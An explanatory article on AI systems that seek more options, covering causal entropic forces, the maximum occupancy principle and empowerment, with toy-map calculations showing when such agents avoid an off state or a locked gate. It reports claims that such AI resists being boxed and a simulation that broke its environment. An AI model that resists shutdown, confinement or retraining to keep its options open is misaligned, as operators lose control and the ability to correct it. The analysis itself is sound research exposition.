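# AI systems that seek fewer constraints, and why they are hard to control

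## Background: options, constraints and time horizons

An option-seeking system is an AI system that tends to act in ways that leave it more possible futures. It may avoid dead ends, gather resources useful for many purposes, or prefer an open door to a closed one even when its task involves nothing behind the door. Some researchers build such systems on purpose, because a machine that keeps its options open can do sensible things, such as balancing a pole, without being given a task. In other systems, the tendency is a by-product of a different goal.

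The operator of a system, meaning the person or organisation entitled to direct, limit, correct and switch it off, controls it largely by taking options away. A system that favours having more options therefore conflicts with its operator, even when its task is harmless. How serious the conflict is depends on what counts as an option and how far ahead the system looks. The terms for describing this precisely come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

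### Agents, states and rewards

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell applies the word to humans, robots, corporations and thermostats, and notes that it does not imply acting on someone else's behalf. It does not imply having a mind either. Saying that an agent "seeks" something describes a regular pattern in its behavior.

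The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the situation that must include everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent then picks one of the actions available in that state. The world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a single number.

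One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs out and a person has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. For example, one policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

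The can robot's designers decide which actions are available to it. They left recharging off the list when the battery is high because they thought it would be foolish then. The reward also comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto draw the line around the agent at what it can change at will, so the motors, the sensors and the calculation of the reward count as part of the environment, even when all of them sit inside the robot's casing. The agent may know exactly how the reward is calculated and still be unable to change it. This boundary is a convention of the model, though, and nothing guarantees that a real machine cannot alter what lies outside it.

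The agent aims to maximise the return, which is the reward added up over time. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Sutton and Barto warn designers to reward only what they ultimately want. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The warning applies directly to option-seeking, because having options is a subgoal for most purposes, yet some designs reward it.

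### Discounting and the time horizon

A time horizon is how far ahead a system counts consequences. The simplest kind is a fixed number of steps, after which nothing counts. The more common device is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call it myopic. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards is finite even if the task never ends.

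A discount factor γ has no sharp cut-off, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual summary figure, an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. This is roughly proportional to the number of steps over which a reward loses half its weight. For γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps and a reward loses half its weight in about 7. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the reward loses half its weight in about 69. A small increase in γ can therefore make a system plan ten times further ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists average-reward problems among its horizon types. These use no discounting, so the agent maximises its long-run average reward and gives the near future no special weight.

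*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) treats discounting as a 1−γ chance at each step that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward. The average wait for that event is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the effective horizon. Permanent shutdown has the same form, so an agent that faces a 1 in 100 chance of shutdown at each step, whatever it does, should plan like an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. The equivalence fails, and the control problem starts, once the agent's own actions can change the chance of shutdown.

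### Counting reachable states

On the simplest definition, one situation offers a system more options than another if the system could reach more states from it within its time horizon. With a horizon of five steps, for example, the count includes every state that some policy would reach from the starting state in five steps or fewer. A longer horizon can add states to the count but never removes any.

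When actions have uncertain results, a yes-or-no test of whether an agent would reach a state is too crude. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead defines the reachability of one state from another as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps taken. A state the agent already occupies scores 1, and a state that no policy can reach scores 0. With γ = 0.9, a state exactly three steps away scores about 0.73. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and the score is the highest probability of ever reaching the state under any policy. Adding up the scores of all states gives a graded count of reachable states, in which nearer states weigh more if γ is below 1.

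All such counts treat every state as equally good. Economists met the same problem earlier, when they tried to rank menus by the freedom they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) found that three plausible-looking axioms left only one possible rule, counting the options, which they called naive. By that rule, a diner has more freedom with a choice of ten nearly identical wines than with a choice of wine, beer or water.

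Ordinary judgements of freedom are fairly close to the naive rule. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals on behalf of other people. When asked which menu gave more freedom, a large majority answered as if they were judging by menu size. When asked which menu was better overall, they gave more weight to the quality of the hospitals, and their rules varied a good deal. Menu size therefore seems a defensible measure of freedom but a poor measure of how well off anyone is.

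For a machine, another problem is that the count depends on how finely someone has divided the world into states. Nobody can list the states open to a software agent with a web browser and a payment card. Outside toy models, counting reachable states is a way to reason about such an agent, but the numbers are not measurements.

### Constraints and the operator's five levers

A constraint is anything that stops a system from reaching a state or taking an action that it otherwise could. Locked doors and missing passwords are both constraints. Krakovna and colleagues contrast constraints with penalties, which subtract from the reward but leave the action available. Their example is a robot asked to make an omelette. A constraint against making the starting state unreachable would stop the robot from breaking any eggs, while a penalty would let it break them if the reward for the omelette were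 large enough.

Operators have five main levers.

- **Switching off** puts the system in a state where it can do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also use a one-step version, a "noop" action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.
- **Confining** removes states. A program in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, cannot touch files outside it.
- **Withholding permissions** removes actions, for instance by blocking payments until a person approves them.
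- **Capping resources** such as money or computing time cuts off whatever lies beyond the budget.
- **Retraining** changes the goal.

Unlike the other constraints, retraining leaves the system's available options unchanged and alters which ones it chooses. It removes options only relative to the system's current goal, because the system can no longer reach futures in which it continues to pursue that goal.

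*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these controls operators of real products have, using the public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents as it stood at the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop, and some business platforms only let operators stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or a similar form of isolation, and eight had documented limits on their tools' permissions and actions. The index did not test the products, so some of the missing controls may exist, although they are of little use to people who cannot find out about them.

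Developers also try to build restraint into the system itself. In a published document on how its Claude models should behave, the AI company Anthropic instructs them not to undermine the ability of their legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems, and to avoid acquiring resources or influence beyond what the current task needs. Unlike a cap, these instructions leave the forbidden actions available. They work through the model's policy, so they are only as reliable as the training that instilled them.

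### Three routes to seeking fewer constraints

Systems come to favour situations with fewer constraints by different routes, and the differences affect what an operator can do about it.

Some AI systems are designed to seek more options as an end in itself. They are rewarded for causal path entropy, a measure of how diverse the agent's possible future paths are, or for empowerment, the amount of information the agent's actions can send into its own future. Similarly, a patient might prefer to live in a town with three hospitals rather than one, even while intending to use the same hospital every time.

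Other systems search without a fixed goal. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Constraints can cut its search short even when it has no particular goal beyond them, much as a locked gate stops a visitor who is exploring a city by turning down whichever street is new.

Other systems seek options because they help achieve some other goal. A driver might fill the tank before deciding where to go, because fuel helps with nearly any destination. Something sought as a means to a goal is called instrumental. One way to measure the instrumental value of a state is formal power, the average value an agent could obtain from that state over many possible goals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects any sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and defend itself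 against interference to achieve that objective.

The patient, the visitor and the driver can look alike from the outside, since all three pass up the smaller set of possibilities. Ferreira and colleagues had to distinguish the patient's motive from the driver's in people, and their method also applies to AI systems. They looked for comparisons in which a person judged that one menu gave more freedom while the best item on the other was at least as good. Anyone who still called the freer menu better overall placed some value on freedom for its own sake. More than 80% of participants did this at least once, and it happened in 48% of the cases where the test applied.

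To run the same test on a machine, a tester would offer it extra options that cannot help with its task and record whether it takes them. However, anyone unsure of what they will want later has an instrumental reason to prefer more options now. Ferreira and colleagues checked that this preference for flexibility did not explain their results, and a tester of machines would have to do the same. A system that searches for novelty would probably take the extra options too, but it should take them less often once it has explored them.

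### A small world

Researchers often test ideas about agents on toy maps in which each cell is a state. The map below is small enough to work through by hand. An agent begins in the start room and moves one step at a time.

| Place | Cells | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Start room | 1 | Leave through a one-way door to the pen, the corridor or the off state; it cannot stay |
| Pen | 4 | Stay, or move to any other pen cell in one step |
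| Corridor | 3 | Stay, or go one cell forward; from the last cell, step to any yard cell if the gate is open |
| Yard | 16 | Stay, or move to any other yard cell in one step |
| Off state | 1 | Nothing; the agent cannot leave |

The agent enters the corridor at the near end, and the gate is at the far end, between the last corridor cell and the yard. While the gate is shut, an agent in the corridor cannot leave it. Once the agent leaves the start room, it cannot return. Moves always succeed, and the agent knows the map.

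None of the cells carries a reward. The objective is specified separately, so the same map can be used for a system that maximises its options, one that looks for new cells, or one that has a task in a particular cell. Whatever the objective, the layout has a small space close by and a larger one several steps away, so the time horizon can affect the system's behaviour.

The operator holds the off switch and the key to the gate. The switch puts the agent in the off state. Locking the gate constrains the agent in two ways, by confining it to one side and by removing the action of stepping through.

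## Causal entropy: seeking the widest range of future paths

A designer can give a system no goal except keeping many future paths open. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer gave this idea a mathematical form taken from physics. They simulated simple mechanical systems under this drive and reported behaviour that resembled tool use and cooperation. Wissner-Gross then drew conclusions about AI, including that it may resist confinement by its nature. The simulations support much weaker claims, and a mathematical objection casts doubt on whether the published formula explains even the simulated behaviour.

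### Path entropy and the force

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one of them. The entropy is lower if some outcomes are more likely than others. Physical systems tend to drift towards conditions that can come about in many ways, and physicists call this tendency an entropic force. A stretched rubber band contracts largely because its long molecules can take many more shapes when the band is slack.

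An ordinary entropic force depends on the arrangements a system could have at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements with paths, meaning the whole histories that a system could follow from its present state over a fixed stretch of time. The causal path entropy of a state X is:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

The sum runs over every path of duration τ that starts at X, and becomes an integral when the system moves continuously. Pr(path | X) is the probability of a path given that starting state, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. The causal entropic force is then:

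F = T_c ∇S_c

The gradient ∇S_c gives the direction and steepness of the fastest rise in path entropy, so the force pushes the system towards states with more diverse futures.

The formula has two free parameters. The time horizon τ sets how far ahead the paths run, and the "causal path temperature" T_c sets how strong the force is relative to other forces on the system, such as gravity. If τ shrinks to zero, the force vanishes because there are no futures left to compare. It also vanishes if the surroundings look the same from every position, or if the system and its environment are fully deterministic, since every state then has exactly one future.

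That last case shows an odd feature of the definition, which counts the futures that chance could produce, whether or not the system could choose between them. In the simulations, a source of random heat gives the moving parts a small kick at short intervals. To find the force, one takes each possible first kick, weights its direction by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable, and averages the results. The paths cover every object in the simulated world, including objects that the force does not act on, so a disc can gain path entropy by setting another disc free.

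### Path entropy in the small world

Path entropy is easy to work out by hand on the map of the pen, corridor and yard. Suppose the agent picks each move at random, with equal probability, from those available. In the pen it has four moves at each step, counting staying put, so three steps give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely paths, or 6 bits of entropy. In the yard it has 16 moves at each step, which gives 4,096 paths, or 12 bits. The off state has only one path, so its entropy is 0 bits.

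But an agent in the start room cannot step straight into the yard. It has to compare the pen with the near end of the corridor, where it has only two moves. With the gate open, the path entropies in bits are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Pen | Near end of corridor | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.8 | 24 |

At horizons of up to five steps, a system that favours path entropy would enter the pen. At six or more, it would take the corridor. If the operator locks the gate, the corridor never provides more than 4 bits, and the system would enter the pen at any horizon.

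The switching point depends on how one interprets the theory. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, treat every future path as equally likely, so the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the number of paths it leads to. By that rule the corridor overtakes the pen at four steps, with 315 paths against 256. The switch comes later under a random walk because the walker often lingers in the corridor. Mann and Garnett also interpret the principle more modestly, as an expression of an observer's ignorance of what agents will do in the long run, which need not describe a drive inside the agents.

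Path entropy also shares a weakness with counts of reachable states. If someone divided each pen cell into four and let the agent move freely among the smaller cells, the pen would score as high as the yard.

### The four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer began with a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion could take it along the widest variety of paths. If the particle had only diffused, its most likely position would still have been where it started.

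They then applied the force to a cart with a freely swinging pole that initially hung straight down. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Their explanation is that from the upright position it takes little energy to move the pole to any other angle. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through every angle, but it would commit the pole to one direction of rotation and so narrow the range of possible motions.

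In the tool-use puzzle, a small disc sat inside a tube too narrow for a larger disc to enter, and another small disc lay outside. Under the force, the large disc knocked the loose small disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around.

The cooperation puzzle had two discs in separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of a string. The string ran around a bar that held a third disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling both ends together worked far better than pulling one. They also started the two discs at uneven positions, so the discs had to time their pulls. With a separate force on each, the discs lined up and pushed down on the handles together, which brought the third disc within reach of both.

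All four systems showed non-trivial behaviour when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. The force's characteristic energy, k_B T_c, had to exceed that of the system's own dynamics, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon τ had to exceed the system's characteristic time, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

This account relies heavily on the words "tool" and "cooperation". In the LessWrong discussion thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, one commenter objected that anybody can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The objection is a little unfair, because Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled both puzzles on experiments with animals such as chimpanzees, crows and elephants. But in worlds with so few objects, freeing the one that is trapped is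 an obvious way to add possible paths. The puzzles therefore give little idea of what the same drive would do in a cluttered world with thousands of ways to add them.

The particle in the box is even weaker evidence, because other objectives produce the same result. In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026), a simulated ball also stays in the interior of its box, under an objective that penalises touching the walls because they absorb energy.

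### What Wissner-Gross conjectured about AI

In the paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer offer their force as a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross was bolder in the press. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he calls the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and says that the software, named Entropica, determines its own objective. The second claim is misleading, because the software's makers fixed its objective, which was to increase path entropy, even though nobody programmed it specifically to balance a pole. Two outside researchers gave Inside Science mixed reactions. Simon DeDeo, who studies biological and social systems, found the paper provocative and "not science as usual". Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, wanted to understand how the system got its impressive results but had some reservations, which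 he thought might come from differences in jargon.

The claims that bear on control come from *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an io9 interview from the same year. Wissner-Gross described an earlier version of the balancing experiment that used a pogo stick. Entropica found that it could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular way, and he compared this to an AI trying to break out of a box. The published paper does not include the episode. By his account, the software exploited a fault in its simulated world, a familiar kind of failure, and nothing in his account suggests that it affected anything outside the program. Still, a search for more paths would turn up faults like this one, because they let the system reach strange new states.

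Wissner-Gross also told io9 that, according to the theory, AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". This is almost true by definition for a system that really does maximise path entropy, provided that its horizon and its model of the world extend beyond the box. If intelligence in general arises from maximising path entropy, as he conjectures, then every intelligent machine would resist being boxed. Four toy simulations cannot establish that, and he put it conditionally himself.

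In the interview, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control all possible futures. This reverses the usual story, in which a machine becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world. In the simulations, a drive for more futures does produce clever-looking behaviour. But the software already had a working model of its world, which it used to predict the consequences of each push. The drive made use of this foresight, which is a large part of what we ordinarily call intelligence, but did not create it.

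When io9 asked whether a superintelligence that maximised causal entropy would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He pointed to the cooperation puzzle as a sign that such systems don't have to compete, since they would cooperate whenever cooperation opened up more possibilities.

### Does the formula produce a force at all?

The most serious technical objection came within the year, when Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, proved that the causal entropic force is zero whenever time advances in steps and the random noise is the same in every state. According to Kappen, the published examples meet both conditions.

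When a system's next state depends only on its present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy added at each step. In the systems considered here, the randomness in each step follows a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its width. If that width is the same everywhere, path entropy is the same for every starting state, so it has no gradient and produces no force.

The small world avoids this result only because a random move adds more entropy in some places than in others, 2 bits in the pen and 4 bits in the yard. If every cell on the map had four equally likely moves, each step would add 2 bits everywhere, and a hall of a thousand cells would score no higher than the four-cell pen. Path entropy measures how many ways the future can branch, not how far apart the branches end up, so it is a worse guide to freedom of movement than the pictures of particles and poles suggest.

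Shrinking the time steps does not fix the formula, because the path entropy then grows without limit. One can replace the path entropy with a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system. The relative entropy does vary from state to state, but Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify a reference system.

Kappen allowed for exceptions. States near the walls would have fewer futures if the walls absorbed whatever touched them. In the published examples, however, objects bounce off the walls, and Kappen showed that bouncing leaves the entropy unchanged. The proof may also fail when the calculation covers only some of the moving parts. Kappen wrote that this second exception might explain the results for the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole.

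The simulations probably showed a force because a program has to estimate path entropy from a limited sample of paths, and the estimate can measure something other than what the formula defines. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, give an example from their own later simulations of the same force. They approximate the diversity of futures by how widely each sampled path spreads around its average position. A path that runs into an obstacle spreads less, so their estimate does change with location. Their 800 simulated agents stayed scattered at random when the sampled paths were short, and formed chains and then a pattern of cells as the paths grew longer. If Wissner-Gross and Freer's program worked similarly, the behaviour they simulated is real, but it is caused by a preference for room to move,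 which their formula does not express.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, complains mainly about credit. He compares the paper's equations with those of a model he published in 2004, in which moving particles form an elastic body, and the two sets have the same form. However, his model assigns probabilities to a system's states, while Wissner-Gross and Freer assign them to its future paths. Canessa also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of paths "only partially true". He supports this with an alternative statistical description but gives no case in which the claim fails. A commenter in the LessWrong thread also complained about credit, on behalf of a research group that had long studied the similar idea of empowerment.

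### The maximum occupancy principle

A later theory puts the agent's own choices at the centre. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that maximises:

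value of s = expected sum of γᵗ × [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's action in state s, so it is high when the agent chooses unpredictably among many actions. H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the state that follows an action, so it is high when the result of the action is hard to predict. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ is the discount factor. The paper proves that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few simple conditions, chiefly that rare transitions count for more and that the occupancy of a two-step path is the sum over its steps.

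Like Kappen's analysis, this theory implies that the best policy in open space, where every place offers the same moves, is to wander at random. Purposeful behaviour appears when some states offer more actions than others, and above all when some states are dead ends. In an absorbing state, such as death or the off state, the agent can do only one thing forever, so the value of that state is zero. The paper therefore describes the framework as having an implicit "survival instinct", even though survival is not part of the objective.

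In the small world, this tendency depends strongly on the horizon. Suppose an agent with α = 1 and β = 0 is in the start room with the gate open. With a discount factor of 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, the best policy enters the pen 52% of the time, the corridor 35% and the off state 13%. With the same objective but a discount factor of 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, the agent almost always takes the corridor, and its chance of entering the off state is below one in 700 million.

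Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds, mostly with α = 1 and β = 0. One has four rooms with food in a corner of each, and an agent that loses a unit of energy at every step. The occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms, but headed almost straight for food when its energy ran low. A comparison agent rewarded for food lingered near one source, and a random walker died before exploring much. In another world, a mouse has to get food while a cat chases it. The occupancy-seeking mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, and went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive did the same, but circled clockwise up to 90% of the time.

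The new principle and the causal entropic force produced different behavior with the cart and pole. The episode ended if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. Within those limits, the agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, which the authors describe as dancing, while an agent rewarded for survival held it nearly still. The principle also worked in a far more complex body, a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump or spin without being rewarded for any of it.

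In these experiments, eating and escaping are means to an end. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as reversing the traditional picture of rational agency, so that reward becomes a means of continuing to live and explore. The experiments do not show that such an agent would discover what threatens it in an unfamiliar world, because the researchers always decided which states were fatal and, in most experiments, gave the agent an exact model of its surroundings.

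*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent has full knowledge. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and must visit a source to find out whether it holds food. It moved back and forth between the sources and explored between them, depending on its energy and its beliefs about the food. Agents built on empowerment or on active inference, a theory in which agents try to reduce uncertainty and reach preferred states, mostly stayed near one source.

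When β is above zero, an occupancy agent is rewarded for the unpredictability of the world, so it can be drawn to a room that moves it around at random whatever it does. The β term rewards this noise just as it rewards variety that the agent controls, whereas empowerment depends on the difference between them. A more far-sighted agent spends less time in the room because it cannot reliably get food there.

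### Could the same drive make AI safer?

Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson (2021) draw the opposite conclusion from Wissner-Gross's remarks about boxes. They accept causal entropic forces as a good general predictor of what a superintelligent machine would do, and argue that the drive could protect living things. They reason that maximising future freedom of action means reducing the repeated computation needed to find good solutions to many problems. Because living organisms embody many such solutions, they argue, a safe superintelligence should find organisms intrinsically valuable without its designers having to program a theory of ethics.

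Even if the prediction about superintelligence is right and organisms are a useful store of solutions, valuing what organisms contain doesn't imply keeping them alive and free. A library of genomes, or a small captive population, might supply most of the same solutions and leave the machine more room for everything else. Despite the word "intrinsically", the reasoning also establishes only instrumental value, which would last only as long as organisms remained the most efficient source of solutions.

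Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether such a drive would leave others free. An agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet but not the agent. With β at zero, the agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time in the area where it started. With β equal to α, the fence stayed open nearly all the time. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some variety in its own actions to let the pet move freely. But the pet benefits only because its position is part of the state whose unpredictability the agent seeks, and the agent would have done the same for a rolling ball. The pet also has no power to restrict the agent, as an operator would.

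In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks what it would take for a machine to care about anything, rather than just behave as if it did. He argues that motivation in living things consists of maximising entropy under constraints, and cites causal entropic forcing and maximum occupancy among the theories that support this. In his view, an agent motivated this way can revise its own goals and is not tied to any fixed score, so it has no general tendency to game its reward. He concludes that entropic motivation is necessary for genuine alignment with human values.

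Kiefer does not claim that it is sufficient, and admits that by his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. To show that a machine capable of valuing something would be safe, one would also need a reason to expect it to come to value what people value. He leaves that to culture, education and design, and urges great caution about creating complex artificial life. He also requires hardware in which physical randomness directly drives the machine's thinking, as he believes it does in living things. Entropica and the occupancy agents run on ordinary digital computers, so by Kiefer's standard they have no genuine motivation, and his argument gives no reason to expect them to behave well.

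## Empowerment: seeking the most control over the future

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future, not how many futures are possible. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can send to its later observations. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, eight years before causal entropic forces. For most of the time since, researchers could calculate it only in small or simple worlds. In October 2026, a group applied it to a complex survival game, where agents with no other goal collected materials, made tools and fought off enemies.

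### Actions as messages

In the theory of communication, the capacity of a channel is the most information it can reliably carry. Empowerment treats the world as a channel, with the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observations as the message received. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give this definition for a horizon of n steps:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of [H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)]

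Here s is the starting state, A is a sequence of n actions, and Sₙ is what the agent observes after the last of them. H(Sₙ | s) is the entropy of that observation, and H(Sₙ | A, s) is the entropy that remains once the actions are known. The difference is how much information the actions give about the observation. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do from s, whether or not it does.

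In a deterministic world, the actions settle the outcome, and the second entropy is zero. The first is largest when every outcome the agent can reach is equally likely. Empowerment is then simply the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes:

Eₙ(s) = log₂(number of observations the agent can reach in n steps)

This is the number of reachable states on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds one bit. Klyubin and his colleagues first demonstrated it in a 10-by-10 maze, where the agent could step in four directions or stand still. With a horizon of five steps, the cells scored between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the lowest-scoring cell and 46 from the highest-scoring one.

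Salge and his co-authors use owning a corkscrew as an example of the motive. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining every future occasion when they might need it. Salge and his co-authors suggest that evolution may have given animals a general preference for being prepared, and that a robot could use the same preference when it has no task.

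### A room with a random screen

Suppose a screen in a room shows one of 16 pictures at each step, chosen at random. Each step adds 4 bits of path entropy, as much as a step in the yard of the small world. But an agent in the room has no empowerment, because its actions don't affect the picture. The entropy of what it sees is 4 bits even when its actions are known, so the difference is zero.

If the agent is then given a remote control that selects the picture, the entropy per step is still at most 4 bits, but empowerment rises from zero to 4 bits. If the remote works only half the time, and the screen otherwise shows a random picture, empowerment is 1.17 bits. This is well below half of 4 because the noise produces the same kinds of picture as the agent's choices, so an observer cannot tell which of the two produced a given picture.

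Empowerment also avoids Kappen's objection that path entropy cannot distinguish a thousand-cell hall from a four-cell pen. The hall and the pen have the same empowerment at one step, but with a long enough horizon the hall's is almost 10 bits, while the pen's is still 2.

The two measures are nevertheless related. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a general quantity, the information that a sequence of actions carries about a later sequence of states. This quantity becomes ordinary empowerment when the agent acts throughout and only the final state counts, and a variant of the causal entropic force when the agent acts only once, at the start, and the whole path afterwards counts.

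### The small world at different horizons

This table shows the empowerment, in bits, of each place an agent can enter from the start room when the gate is open. It also includes the yard for comparison.

| Steps ahead | Pen | Near end of corridor | Yard | Off state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 4.25 | 4 | 0 |

The pen scores 2 bits at every horizon, because the agent can reach all four of its cells in one step and can never leave. From the near end of the corridor, the agent can reach two cells in one step, three in two steps, and 19 in three steps (the three corridor cells and the 16 in the yard). An agent that moves to where its empowerment is highest would therefore enter the pen at horizons of one or two steps, and the corridor at three or more. An agent that maximizes path entropy would switch to the corridor only at six steps.

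In the table, the near end of the corridor scores higher than the yard at three steps or more, because an agent that moves forward can't go back. A system that favours path entropy would walk on into the yard, while one that maximises empowerment would stay in the first corridor cell, where it could reach 19 places but would have no reason to visit any of them.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hiker to distinguish potential from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the control an agent could exert from where it is, and it is greatest for a hiker at the summit, where every trail is available. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of behaviours exerts, such as walking down different trails. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there.

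If the operator locks the gate, the empowerment of the stationary agent in the corridor falls from 4.25 bits to 1.58, even though the agent was never going to use the gate.

Looking further ahead can remove an agent's preferences. In the maze, an agent with a long enough horizon could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than another. It only happens among places the agent can move between freely. The doors of the small world are one-way, so the pen stays 2.25 bits worse than the corridor at any horizon beyond two, and the off state stays at zero.

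### The bridge over lava

An agent that seeks empowerment can seem to follow a plan even though it has no final goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. It could walk, climb one block, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. A stream of lava cut the world in two, with the agent on the smaller side. Touching the lava killed the agent, which meant only that it could no longer move.

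The agent had an exact model of this world. At each turn it estimated the 15-step empowerment of the state that each of its 12 possible actions would lead to. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, so it simulated 1,000 at random and counted the locations where it ended up. Then it took the action with the highest estimate.

The agent usually picked up a block from the ground near the lava, set it down over the middle of the stream and crossed. It built this bridge within 50 turns, although it was only looking for the best next state. Holding a block scored well because the agent used it to cross in some of the 1,000 imagined sequences, and placing the block scored higher because the agent crossed in many more of them. Each state's score already reflected what the agent could do later, so a simple rule for choosing actions was enough.

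The agent also avoided the lava, even though it wasn't penalized for dying, because a dead agent can reach only one location and so has zero empowerment. In another world, lava spread slowly across the ground from one corner. Different runs ended with the agent on an island it had built in the flow, in a cave it had dug, or behind a dam and a trench. The runs differed only in which action sequences the agent happened to sample.

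### Scaling Empowered Agents

Counting outcomes doesn't work in large worlds because an agent cannot try every sequence of actions from every state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two policies together.

At the start of each attempt, the first policy receives a random list of numbers that identifies a skill, and it behaves differently for different lists. A classifier then receives the agent's starting state and its state some time later, and predicts which skill the agent was using. The policy earns reward when the classifier is right, so it learns skills that lead to recognisably different results. The more accurate the classifier is, the more information must be passing from the choice of skill to the outcome. This gives an estimate of empowerment that, in theory, does not exceed the true empowerment of the starting state.

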